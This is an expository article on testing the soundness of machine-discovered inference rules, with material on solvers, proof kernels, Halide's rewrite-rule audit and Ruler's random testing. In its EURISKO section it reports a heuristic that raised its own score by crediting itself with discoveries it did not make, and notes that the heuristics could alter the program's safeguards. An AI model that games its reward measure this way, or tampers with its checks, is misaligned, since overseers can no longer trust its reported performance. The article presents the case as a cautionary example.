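# Checking the soundness of machine-discovered inference rules

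## What an inference rule is and when it is sound

An inference rule is a pattern that licenses a conclusion whenever premises of a given form hold. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Mathematical proofs rely on inference rules, as do many databases and compilers. For most of the history of logic, people wrote the rules themselves, usually with an argument for each. Programs now find rules too. Some enumerate expressions and keep the pairs that appear equal, some generalise from stored facts, some extract patterns from trained neural networks, and some prompt a language model for candidates. These programs don't necessarily provide a reason to believe the rules they find, so somebody has to work out whether each rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

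### The parts of a rule

Logicians usually write a rule with its premises above a line and its conclusion below. Modus ponens looks like this:

```
P → Q
P
------
Q
```

The letters P and Q are variables that can stand for any statements, provided each letter stands for the same statement throughout. To apply the rule, a person or a program finds established statements that match the premises, identifies what each letter stands for, and substitutes those statements into the conclusion. For example, given "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even" and "12 is divisible by 4", P is "12 is divisible by 4" and Q is "12 is even", so the rule yields "12 is even".

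The match must cover a whole statement. UT Austin's *Inference Rules Preserve Truth* includes a separate note on this restriction. The rule that leads from "P and Q" to "P" is safe on whole statements, but inside a negation it would turn the true statement "it is not the case that 6 is both even and divisible by 4" into the false statement "6 is not even". A rewrite rule, by contrast, replaces one expression with another of equal meaning, such as x + 0 with x. It can act on any part of a formula because the replacement leaves the truth of the whole unchanged.

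Many rules also carry a side condition, a requirement that must hold before the rule is applied. One may conclude a = b from a × c = b × c, provided that c is not zero. Without this condition, 3 × 0 = 5 × 0 would give 3 = 5. The rule for "for all" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) is roughly that a claim proved about an object t may be extended to every object, provided that t occurs neither in the assumptions nor in the general claim itself. The ban on t in the assumptions corresponds to the mathematician's "let n be a natural number", where the result holds for all n if the proof assumed nothing special about n. Without that ban, the assumption "7 is prime" would yield "every number is prime".

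Without the ban on t in the general claim, the rule would allow false conclusions. For example, "7 = 7" needs no assumptions, but one could read it as the claim "x = 7", made about the number 7, and then generalise to "every number equals 7".

### True in every case

Whether a rule preserves truth depends on what its symbols mean. Logicians specify the meaning with an interpretation, which fixes a collection of objects and assigns an object to each name and a set of objects (or of pairs, triples and so on) to each predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines an argument as valid if no interpretation makes its premises all true and its conclusion false. A rule is sound if every argument of its form is valid. A case with true premises and a false conclusion is a counterexample, and one counterexample shows that a rule is unsound.

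For modus ponens, only the truth or falsity of P and Q matters, not their content, so there are four cases. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false.

| P | Q | P → Q | Both premises (P → Q, P) true? | Conclusion Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | false | false | no | false |
| false | true | true | no | true |
| false | false | true | no | false |

Modus ponens is sound because its conclusion is true in the top row, the only row where both premises are true. The other rows don't affect its soundness.

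A common fallacy, affirming the consequent, swaps the second premise with the conclusion. It leads from P → Q and Q to P.

| P | Q | P → Q | Both premises (P → Q, Q) true? | Conclusion P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | false | false | no | true |
| false | true | true | yes | **false** |
| false | false | true | no | false |

The row with P false and Q true is a counterexample. For example, it is true that if 6 is divisible by 4 then 6 is even, and 6 is even, but 6 is not divisible by 4. In the top row, where P and Q are both true, the fallacy gives a true conclusion, so someone who tried it only on 8, 12 and 16 would notice nothing wrong.

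A four-row table takes a minute to check, but each additional variable doubles the number of rows, and a table for thirty variables has more than a billion. The textbook chapter *Proof Systems for Propositional Logic* points out that no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. If the variables range over all whole numbers, no finite table can cover every case, so checking soundness requires a proof.

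Whether a rule is sound can also depend on how its variables are interpreted. For example, the rule "from x > y and y > z, infer x > z + 1" is sound if the variables stand for whole numbers, because y is at least z + 1 and x is at least y + 1, so x is at least z + 2. If the variables can also stand for fractions, the rule is unsound. A counterexample is x = 1, y = 0.5 and z = 0, where both premises are true but x is equal to z + 1, not greater.

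### From single rules to whole derivations

A derivation is a numbered list of statements in which each line is either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Some derivations have millions of lines, too many for a reader to check each one against the facts. We can still justify trusting the last line with a short argument by induction.

If every rule used in a derivation is sound, then every line of the derivation is true in any interpretation that makes all the premises true. Line 1 has no earlier lines to draw on, so it must be a premise and is therefore true. Each later line is either a premise, which is true by assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. If those earlier lines are true, the new line is also true because the rule is sound. So every line is true, including the last, however long the derivation is.

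*Proof Systems for Propositional Logic* applies this argument to a system with nine axiom patterns and modus ponens as its only rule. Axioms may appear on any line without support, so one must also check that each axiom is true in every case. Rules that open a temporary assumption ("suppose X; then Y follows; so if X then Y") need slightly more care, because a line inside such a passage need not be true outright. LibreTexts' *Soundness for Derivations*, a chapter from a 1989 primer by the philosopher Paul Teller, therefore attaches to each line the set of premises and assumptions in force at that point. The induction then shows that every line is true whenever its own set is. The induction can also depend on a rule's side conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the proof, the step for the "there exists" rule works only because the rule's side condition keeps the arbitrary name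 out of the conclusion and the remaining assumptions.

Soundness can be checked one rule at a time. Anyone who adds a rule to a sound system has to examine only that rule, not the endless derivations that will use it. But a single unsound rule removes the guarantee from every derivation in which it appears. In classical logic the damage can go further, because any statement follows from a statement and its negation. Suppose someone adds affirming the consequent to an otherwise sound system. From the true premises "if 6 is divisible by 4, then 6 is even" and "6 is even", the system can then derive "6 is divisible by 4". Since "6 is not divisible by 4" is also true and available as a premise, the other rules can derive 3 = 5 or anything else.

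### What soundness leaves open

A set of rules is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. Modus ponens on its own is sound but far from complete. For example, "P or Q" follows from P, but modus ponens can't derive it from P alone. The rule "from anything, conclude anything" is complete but unsound, because it also derives conclusions that don't follow from the premises.

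Soundness is also fairly easy to achieve. The rule "from P, conclude P" is sound. So is any rule whose premises can never hold, such as "from x < x, conclude x = 17", because a counterexample would have to make the premises true. A program that looked only for soundness could produce a vast number of rules like these. Unsound rules, meanwhile, are often useful. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash, sees a child with a rash and thinks of measles is affirming the consequent, but may well be right. The diagnosis is a good guess that the doctor can check with a blood test.

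Accuracy on a sample is probably the easiest property to confuse with soundness when a computer produces a rule with a score attached. Consider the rule that if n is a whole number from zero upwards, then n² + n + 41 is prime. It is right for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the rule is unsound despite forty successes in a row. Confidence, the usual score for rules learned from data, also measures accuracy on a sample. It is the share of a rule's predictions that the available data count as correct. The induction argument needs rules that never fail, and even a highly accurate rule becomes unreliable over many steps. If each step of an argument is right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, a hundred steps in a row are all right only about 37 percent of the time.

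A sound rule can still give a false conclusion when a premise is false. For example, "If 9 is prime, then 9 has exactly two divisors" is true. From this and the false premise "9 is prime", modus ponens gives "9 has exactly two divisors", which is false because 1, 3 and 9 all divide 9. Philosophers also call a single argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true, but the soundness of a rule does not depend on whether the premises it is applied to are true.

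### Programs that check rules and stores of facts

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that checks whether some choice of values makes a logical formula about numbers, bit strings or similar objects true. To test a rule, the user gives the solver the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. Any solution is a counterexample, which the solver can print. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the rule is sound. For the rule about x, y and z above, the query is x > y, y > z and x ≤ z + 1. This has no solution over the whole numbers but many over the fractions, so the user has to tell the solver which kind of number is meant. On harder kinds of formula, a solver may also give up without an answer, leaving it unknown whether the rule is sound.

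Solvers are fast because their makers have optimised them heavily, and some have bugs. *Proof Systems for Propositional Logic* mentions this about SAT solvers, which are simpler solvers that handle only true-or-false variables, and adds that most modern ones can write out a proof for an independent program to check. This proof is called a proof certificate.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof, whether the proof comes from a person, a search procedure or a language model. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the checking. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that keeping it small is useful because a reader who trusts it can ignore any bugs in the much larger software that found the proof. Programmers call this principle the de Bruijn criterion.

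A kernel is in effect a set of inference rules written as code, so it too can be unsound. While working to verify a checker for Lean proofs, Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, found a soundness bug that is now gone. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of such bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. In response, Breitner built a checker with a proof of its correctness. Within months it was used on the 17 million lines of Lean in which Levent Alpöge, working with an AI system, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that proof passed several independent checkers, two of which have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

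Even a flawless kernel confirms only that a formal statement follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* stresses that whether the statement means what its author intended is a separate matter. For example, someone may correctly prove the x, y, z rule for whole numbers, but the rule is unsound when applied to temperatures.

Many discovered rules concern people, places or molecules, and there the raw material is often a knowledge graph: a store of facts, each linking two things by a named relation. One such fact links J. R. R. Tolkien to Bloemfontein by "born in", and another links Bloemfontein to South Africa by "located in". A Datalog rule is an if-then rule over facts of this kind, with variables and without function symbols:

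```
citizen_of(x, c)  if  born_in(x, t)  and  located_in(t, c)
```

Without function symbols, the rule can only connect things already in the store, so a finite store yields finitely many conclusions.

### Sound with respect to what?

Whether the rule that infers citizenship from birthplace is sound depends on what it has to be true of. Under a formal semantics that lets "citizen of" stand for any relation, the rule is unsound, because nothing in the logic ties citizenship to birthplace. If an added axiom tied them together, the rule would be provably sound relative to that axiom. With respect to the world, Tolkien is a counterexample, because he was born in South Africa but was British. A trained neural network is a third possible standard. If a network that fills gaps in the graph predicts South African citizenship for Tolkien and agrees with the rule about everyone else, the rule is sound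 for the network, even though its conclusion about Tolkien is false.

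## How discovered rules differ from hand-written ones

A person who writes an inference rule usually has a reason to believe it, such as a proof on paper or years of experience with the subject. A program keeps a rule it discovers because the rule did well on some measure, which depends on the search method and is rarely soundness itself.

### Four routes to a rule

Some programs discover rules by building every expression up to a certain size from a small vocabulary, such as x, y, 0, + and min, and evaluating each one on a set of sample inputs. Two expressions with identical outputs become a candidate rule. For example, x + 0 and x agree on every sample, so the program proposes replacing x + 0 with x. Ruler and Enumo, two tools from compiler research, work roughly this way. The number of matching pairs grows very quickly as expressions get larger, so these tools look for a small set of rules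 from which the other matches follow.

Other programs generalise from examples. The user supplies cases with known answers, and the program looks for conditions that separate the cases with one answer from the rest. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an influential early method called ID3. It takes positive and negative cases, each described by the same list of attributes, and builds a tree of questions in which each path ends in a verdict. Each path can be read as an if-then rule. Programs of this kind optimise agreement with the examples, usually with some preference for short rules. They include rule miners for knowledge graphs and Meta-DENDRAL, a 1970s program that learned how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer.

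A program can also extract rules from a trained neural network. The network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, called weights, and no single weight can be read as a rule. The program therefore searches for if-then statements that reproduce the network's outputs, either by running the network on many inputs or by analysing the weights directly. It usually optimises fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules agree with the network. A rule that copies the network's mistakes can therefore get a perfect score, as with the network that wrongly identified Tolkien as South African.

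The newest way to discover rules is to describe the subject to a language model, perhaps with a few examples, and have it write candidate rules, often with an explanation for each. Developers train these models to predict text, and then to produce answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. The proposed rules therefore tend to resemble ones that people have written, and many are correct. But the explanation comes from the same process as the rule, so a model can produce a fluent argument for a false rule.

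### Learning rules and learning when to use them

Machine learning also helps with automated reasoning in a much safer way. An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by applying a fixed set of sound rules to the premises and to whatever it has derived so far. The number of possible steps grows so quickly that a prover that chooses them poorly may never finish, so researchers train models to choose the next step. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and points out that these choices typically affect a prover's efficiency, not its correctness.

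ENIGMA uses a trained model to guide a prover called E. E keeps a pool of derived statements and repeatedly picks one to combine with others. ENIGMA turns each waiting statement into a list of numbers, for example by counting how often particular chains of three symbols occur in it. The model converts the list into a score, which E uses to choose the next statement. If the scores are bad, E works on useless statements and may run out of time before it finds a proof. But every statement in the pool came from E's own rules. As long as those rules are sound, E can't derive a falsehood from true premises, however bad the model is.

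A model that learns the rules themselves has no such protection. One version of ENIGMA ignores the names of symbols and records only how many arguments each one takes, so "plus" and "times" look the same. Blaauwbroek and colleagues report that this worked surprisingly well. For a program that only decides what to try next, confusing x + 0 = x with x × 0 = x wastes a little time at most. A program that learned rules from the same simplified descriptions might propose x × 0 = x as a rule, and a prover with that rule could derive 5 = 0, since 5 × 0 is 0.

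Learned guidance can still make a prover less complete. Many systems train a model to select the relevant premises from a large library, and if the model leaves out one that the proof needs, the prover won't find the proof. The user then gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

### An audit of hand-written rules

Hand-written rules may not be a safe baseline for judging discovered ones. Halide, a programming language for fast image processing, is a good test case. Its compiler simplifies expressions with rewrite rules, such as one that replaces max(x, x) with x. The compiler also uses the rules as a quick prover. If they reduce a statement to "true", it can go ahead with an optimisation that depends on that statement. An SMT solver could also prove these statements, but slowly. *Augmenting and Synthesizing Term Rewriting Systems for Use in Compilers* (Newcomb, 2021) compared the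 two on 4,304 expressions from realistic programs. The solver Z3 proved 1,125 in seven and a half minutes, while Halide's rules proved 885 in two seconds.

When Newcomb began the audit, Halide had almost a thousand of these rules and had used them in production for over a year. The developers proved new rules on paper, had a colleague review them, and ran the compiler on many random inputs to look for errors.

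Newcomb had Z3 search for a counterexample to each rule. Z3 settled most of the rules but gave up on 123, nearly all of which involved division or remainders. Newcomb proved those by hand in the proof assistant Coq. The audit found four incorrect rules. One of them, in slightly simpler notation, was:

```
((x + c − 1) / c) × c − x   →   x mod c      if c > 0
```

Division here rounds down to a whole number. The left side rounds x up to a multiple of c and subtracts x, so it gives the distance up to the next multiple. The right side gives the distance down to the previous one. The two distances are always equal when c is 2, but when c is 3 and x is 4, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

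Another eight rules could make the compiler loop forever. This fault is separate from unsoundness, because a sound rule can still loop. For example, "replace x + y with y + x" turns 3 + 5 into 5 + 3, then back into 3 + 5, and so on until the compiler crashes. To prevent such loops, Newcomb defined an ordering of expressions and required every rule to replace an expression with a strictly smaller one. The eight rules violated this requirement, and Newcomb submitted patches that changed or deleted them.

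Four incorrect rules in almost a thousand is a low error rate, and probably reflects the developers' care. But a single unsound rule can corrupt any program the compiler applies it to. For four years, a less closely examined part of the same compiler replaced min(x − y, x − z) with x − min(y, z), when the correct replacement is x − max(y, z). Newcomb found the mistake when 55 test programs crashed with corrupted memory.

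Halide's rules also depended on an assumption that their side conditions didn't state. While the audit was under way, the developers decided that division by zero, which had previously had no defined result, should give zero, and so should the remainder. Consider this rule:

```
(x / y) × y + (x mod y)   →   x
```

The rule is correct for every y except zero. Under the new definition, when y = 0 the left side is 0 whatever x is. The rule's author and the people who wrote the existing tests had assumed that nobody would divide by zero, so the tests couldn't reveal the problem. Newcomb changed the definitions in the checker, ran it again, and found 44 rules that were now incorrect. Two of them had nothing to do with division, and a patch had introduced them after the first audit.

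### Four thousand more rules

Newcomb also built a program to discover new rules for Halide. It starts from expressions that the existing rules fail to simplify and replaces parts of them with variables to get general patterns. For each pattern, it first checks whether the existing rules would work if the terms of a sum or product were in a different order. If not, it searches for a shorter expression that has the same value as the pattern on a few test inputs. Z3 then looks for an input on which the two differ. If Z3 finds one, the program adds it to the tests and searches again. Once Z3 finds no difference, the program replaces specific numbers with symbols and looks for a side condition, which Z3 must also confirm, under which the more general rule still holds.

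Newcomb compared this program with human authors on five earlier changes to Halide, in which developers had written 24 rules by hand. The program produced 42 rules, which covered all but one of the human ones. The exception was "replace x mod x with 0", because the program couldn't handle a remainder with a variable as the divisor. One of the human rules was wrong:

```
min(x, a) < min(x, b) + c   →   false      if a ≥ b + c
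```

With x = 0, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the left side is 0 < 1, which is true, but the rule rewrites it to false. The discovered version included the condition this rule lacks, c ≤ 0.

Programs do not necessarily make fewer mistakes than people. The program's search produces wrong candidates all the time, but Z3 rejects them. The human rules had not gone through that check, and a human rule that passes it is just as trustworthy. Halide's developers later added 59 rules in one change. The program had produced eight of them. People wrote another 28 by generalising those eight and 20 more from scratch, and verified all 48 with the checker. The checker could not verify the last three. Newcomb notes that the early human versions contained many bugs.

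In a larger experiment, the program worked through about 100,000 expressions from real and randomly varied compilations and produced 4,127 new rules, more than four times as many as people had written. Newcomb then compiled 3,072 test programs with and without the new rules. The rules cut peak memory use by more than 10 percent in 197 cases, and by as much as half in some of these, while total compilation time rose by only 0.3 percent. They made no significant difference on the Halide code that Newcomb tested at Google.

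The developers were still reluctant to adopt the whole set. The extra rules made the compiler itself slower to build, and they made the rule set almost impossible to read. One of the discovered rules looks like this:

```
min(x + ((y − x) / a) × a + b, y)   →   y      if 1 ≤ b and −1 ≤ (−1 / a) × a + b
```

For positive a, the last condition means only that b is at least a − 1. A person would probably have written it that way, but nothing in the program favored the clearer version. That version would have let a reader see why the rule works: rounding down to a multiple of a subtracts at most a − 1, and adding b makes up for it.

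Most of the new rules also turned out to be unnecessary for the memory savings. About three-quarters of the rules the program finds come from reordering terms so that existing rules apply, so they add convenience more than new knowledge. In the summer of 2021 a student, Evan Lee, looked for the rules responsible for the savings and found that 11 were enough to achieve them on Halide's standard benchmarks, or 31 counting the versions with terms in a different order. The developers added those 31 to the compiler that August. A person would be unlikely to write 4,127 rules to get the benefit of 11, but a program can easily do so, and somebody then has to work out which ones matter.

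### Soybean diseases

In 1980, decades before Halide, Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published a comparison of two ways to obtain rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. In one, plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the researchers turned the descriptions into formal rules. In the other, a program generalised from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. Each rule measures how well a plant matches a disease instead of giving a plain yes or no, and the system suggests the best match along with any others that come close.

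Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), report how the discovered and hand-written rules performed on 340 cases.

| | Rules from experts | Rules from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |

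The large gap in the first row mainly reflects the experts' rules' weakness in ranking the right disease first, since they nearly always included it among their suggestions. The researchers chose the scoring method and cut-off for each rule set by experiment, so the figures measure a rule set together with its scoring method.

Michie reports similar results from an earlier round of the project, in 1976. The program learned from 307 cases and misdiagnosed only one of 376 new ones, while rules written by Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, reached 83 percent accuracy. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93 percent, then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference. Michie attributes the gap to experts being much better at exercising a complex skill than at describing it. This explanation fits the study well, since the program learned from specialists' diagnoses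 and outperformed their account of how they made them.

None of this shows that the rules were sound. The rules link symptoms to a likely cause, as in diagnosing measles from a rash, and the study measured how often they were right. One of the machine's rules for purple seed stain shows how this can go wrong. A plant can satisfy the rule by meeting either of two sets of conditions, and the shorter set is normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. Presumably those conditions were enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other diseases in the examples, but a seed disease missing from the examples could also meet them. A pathologist who starts from the purple colour is less likely to mistake that disease for purple seed stain.

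Rules learned from examples also depend on whoever recorded the examples. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) relays a note by Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the 1980 results, probably because the public copy of the data differed from the original. In 144 cases, the copy listed the plant's stem as both normal and fallen over. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". A program that learned from this copy would have treated these errors as facts about soybeans.

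The experts' rules also had problems. Their rule for one root disease required less rain than normal, yet all ten cases of it in the public data came from unusually wet conditions. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the machine's required normal or low rainfall. Edwards couldn't determine which rule was right from two versions of the data, which also disagreed.

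### EURISKO and the limits of a score

In EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat first conceived in 1976, the measure of success became a problem. EURISKO searched for new concepts in subjects such as mathematics and circuit design, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try. It stored these heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so it could also create and modify them. Each heuristic had a "worth", a number that reflected how useful it had been.

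Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program studied Lisp, the language it was written in. Lisp has two tests for equality. EQUAL checks whether two lists have the same contents, while EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. EQ is faster, and any two lists that are EQ are also EQUAL. EURISKO inferred this from examples and began to replace EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these replacements were bugs, because two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. The program did arrive at a heuristic that Lenat considered valid: "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time". But "if you can" leaves the side condition unstated, and that condition is the hard part to find.

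Another of EURISKO's early discoveries, a heuristic called H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't at first see why it scored so well. They then found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score even though it had contributed nothing. H59 was a search heuristic, not an inference rule, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was sound. But a program that selects inference rules by score can keep an unsound one in the same way if the score can rise for reasons unrelated to truth.

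Lenat found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard the team might add. The team eventually put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not change it.

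## Rules that pass every test

Programs that discover rewrite rules by enumeration check whether both sides of a candidate rule agree on sample inputs. This measure is harder to inflate than EURISKO's "worth", but a rule that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. How likely that is depends mostly on the kind of arithmetic and on how the program chose its inputs.

### How Ruler finds a rule

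*Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (Nandi, Willsey and colleagues, 2021) describes how Ruler works. The user supplies a grammar, which lists the variables, constants and operators an expression may contain, and an interpreter, which computes an expression's value for given inputs. The user then chooses a method for validating candidate rules.

Ruler starts with the smallest expressions, such as x, y and 0, then adds larger ones in stages. It evaluates every expression on the same list of sample inputs. With three samples, some of the results in ordinary arithmetic look like this:

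| Expression | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 2, y = 3 | x = −1, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| x + 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| x + y | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| y + x | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| x × y | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| x × 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ruler pairs expressions with identical rows to form candidate rules. Here it would pair x + 0 with x, x + y with y + x, and x × 0 with 0, and all three candidates are sound. With only the first column, Ruler would also produce the false candidate x × y = x, since both sides are 0 there. Grouping the expressions by row also saves a lot of time, because Ruler never has to compare expressions whose rows differ.

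Many of the matches would be redundant. Once Ruler has the rule x + y = y + x, it doesn't need a separate rule that (x + y) × z equals (y + x) × z. To avoid this repetition, it keeps its expressions in an e-graph, a table that groups expressions known to be equal into classes. Each entry consists of an operator and the classes it applies to. For example, if a + a and a × 2 are in the same class, a single entry for "this class, plus 1" represents both (a + a) + 1 and (a × 2) + 1. A small table can therefore represent a huge number of expressions. When Ruler merges two classes, larger expressions that differ only in which of the two classes they use become equal too.

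To apply a rule to an e-graph, a program finds every expression that matches the left side, adds the corresponding right side if it is missing, and merges the classes of the two sides. Because it deletes nothing, a rule like "replace x + y with y + x" is harmless, although it would send an ordinary simplifier into a loop. Researchers call this method equality saturation. Ruler applies the rules it has already found to a copy of its e-graph and brings back only the merges, so the table gets no new expressions. It then takes one expression from each class and looks for matching rows among those, which finds only pairs that its existing rules couldn't prove equal.

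There can still be about a million candidates at this point. Ruler ranks them by their form, preferring rules with more variables, fewer constants and shorter sides. It takes a batch from the top, discards the ones that fail validation, and uses the rest to try to prove the remaining candidates. If it can prove a candidate, it drops it as redundant. For example, these three rules about true-or-false values are all sound, but any two of them imply the third:

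```
x xor x      =   false
x and false  =   false
x and false  =   x xor x
```

Ruler repeats the process until no candidates remain, then moves on to larger expressions. The pruning loses very little. On one test with 32-bit words, Ruler produced 188 rules, while a rule finder built into the SMT solver CVC4 produced 1,782. Ruler's rules could derive 98 percent of CVC4's, and CVC4's could derive 91 percent of Ruler's.

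### Random tests, exhaustive tests and a solver

Matching rows only suggest that a rule is sound, so the guarantee has to come from the validation step. Ruler can validate rules with random tests, with an SMT solver, or by trying every input when there are few enough. Schifferer, Ullrich and Hack (2026) write in *Augmenting Rewrite Rule Sets via Knuth-Bendix Completion* that Ruler's rules guarantee only "empirical equivalence", but this is true only when the user validates them with random tests.

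Nandi and colleagues compared these options on 4-bit words, 32-bit words and fractions. A 4-bit word has 16 possible values, so three variables have 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. Ruler can use all of them as its samples, and matching rows are then a proof. This produced 49 rules in 0.2 seconds. Validation with the solver Z3 also produced 49 rules, in about a second. For 32-bit words, even two variables have 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion, and for fractions there are infinitely many.

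For each kind of number, the researchers tried six sets of sample inputs, three random and three made of every combination of a few hand-picked values. They ran each set with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 further random tests per candidate, which makes 24 runs without a solver. They then used a solver to check the rules from each run.

| | Runs without a solver | Stopped on a contradiction | Finished with unsound rules | Finished with only sound rules |
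|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit words | 24 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| 32-bit words | 24 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Fractions | 24 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The one run that finished with unsound rules had two of them and 49 sound ones. The runs that stopped had also accepted an unsound rule. Ruler stops whenever its rules lead it to merge two classes whose sample results differ. Suppose the only samples for x are 0 and 1. Then x × x matches x on both, and Ruler may accept x × x = x as a rule. When it later applies the rule to 1 + 1, it tries to merge (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) with 1 + 1, but the interpreter gives 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Applying a rule to larger expressions in effect tests it on new values. When it stops, Ruler reports the rule that triggered the bad merge, which may not be the unsound one.

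This safeguard worked surprisingly well. It even caught the two unsound 4-bit rules when the researchers reran that case with more time and memory. But it can only catch an error that leads to a visible contradiction within the time and memory allowed. Nandi and colleagues stress that random testing alone can't guarantee soundness.

The choice of samples mattered more than the number of tests. On 32-bit words, all twelve runs with random samples stopped on a contradiction, even with 1,000 extra tests per candidate. The hand-picked samples used values around 0, 1 and the smallest and largest possible words. With 11 or 19 of these values per variable and no solver, Ruler found 46 rules in at most 0.2 seconds, all of them sound. With a solver, it found 47 in about 13 seconds. The runs without a solver also failed when they used only 7 hand-picked values per variable.

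### What a thousand passes are worth

Random tests do poorly on 32-bit words because arithmetic on them has rare exceptions. A computer that multiplies two 32-bit words keeps only the last 32 binary digits of the result. For example, 65,536 is 2¹⁶, so its square is 2³², which in binary is a 1 followed by 32 zeros. The computer drops the 1 and stores zero.

The rule "from x ≠ 0, infer x × x ≠ 0" is sound for ordinary whole numbers but not for 32-bit words. It fails for every nonzero multiple of 65,536, or about one word in 65,000. A thousand random tests would miss all of these about 98.5 percent of the time.

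Other rules fail even more rarely. Consider this one, for 32-bit words that can be negative:

```
max(|x|, 0)   →   |x|
```

The smallest such word is −2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647, so the smallest has no positive counterpart. In the usual wraparound arithmetic, its absolute value is itself, which is negative. The left side of the rule then gives 0 and the right side gives −2,147,483,648. The rule is correct for every other word, so it fails on one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The chance that 1,000 random tests include that input is about one in 4.3 million. A 95 percent chance of finding it requires almost 13 billion random tests, three times as many as trying every word once. Testing a hand-picked list that includes the smallest word reveals the failure immediately.

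After a rule passes n independent random tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is about 3/n. A rule that fails on a share p of inputs passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, a perfect run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if they have treated more than 30 patients.

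After 1,000 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. That limit is useful for a surgical complication, but it is weak evidence that a rule is sound. For a rule with one 32-bit variable, 0.3 percent of the inputs is almost 13 million possible counterexamples. The formula never gives a limit of zero, however large n is.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the same population as the cases in which people will use the rule. A complication rate measured in healthy young patients does not apply to frail old ones. Similarly, real programs use 0, 1 and powers of two far more often than a random number generator produces them. Software that stores fractions as 32-bit words often represents the number 1 as 65,536, so an exception that occurs about once in 65,000 random tests could come up constantly in real use. Hand-picked inputs are better at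 finding such exceptions, but they are not a random sample, so passing them gives no bound on the failure rate.

Rule discovery adds a further complication because the program tests many candidates and keeps the ones that pass. Suppose it starts with a million candidates that each fail on 1 percent of inputs. Each has only about a 0.004 percent chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but on average 43 will pass. A limit that covers all million candidates at once with 95 percent confidence requires replacing the 3 in the formula with about 17. Alternatively, one can test the surviving rules on inputs that were not used to select them.

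### When random tests come close to proof

Rules about fractions are much easier to test. An expression built from +, − and × is a polynomial, and two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. For example, the false rule (x + 1)² = x² + 1 is off by 2x, so every test value except x = 0 exposes it.

This holds with several variables too. Suppose a false rule equates two polynomials of degree at most d, and a tester picks each variable's value at random from a set of s numbers. The rule passes with probability at most d/s. If d is 4 and the set has a million numbers, a false rule passes one test at most four times in a million, and two independent tests at most 16 times in a trillion. The 3/n bound can't rule out a rule that fails very rarely, but a false polynomial rule must fail often here. Absolute values weaken the argument. For example, |x| and x agree on all positive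 numbers, so a tester also needs to include negative ones.

*Mirage* (2024) extends this idea to the calculations inside neural networks. It describes a program that searches for faster ways to carry out such a calculation and has to check that each new version is equivalent to the original. The program evaluates both versions on random inputs, using whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime number to avoid rounding errors. Equivalent versions always pass, and repeated tests can make the chance of accepting a wrong one as small as the user likes. This guarantee covers only programs built from a restricted set of operations, mainly additions, multiplications, divisions and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. According to *Mirage*, random tests provide hardly any guarantee for programs in general.

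A very small chance of error is still not a proof, and some developers prefer a proof when they can get one easily. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes a version of such a tool for a different type of chip, with both a random tester and a formal verifier. The developers rely mainly on the formal verifier, partly because the random tests run slowly in their current setup. But unlike the random tester, the verifier needs a new mathematical rule for every operation they add.

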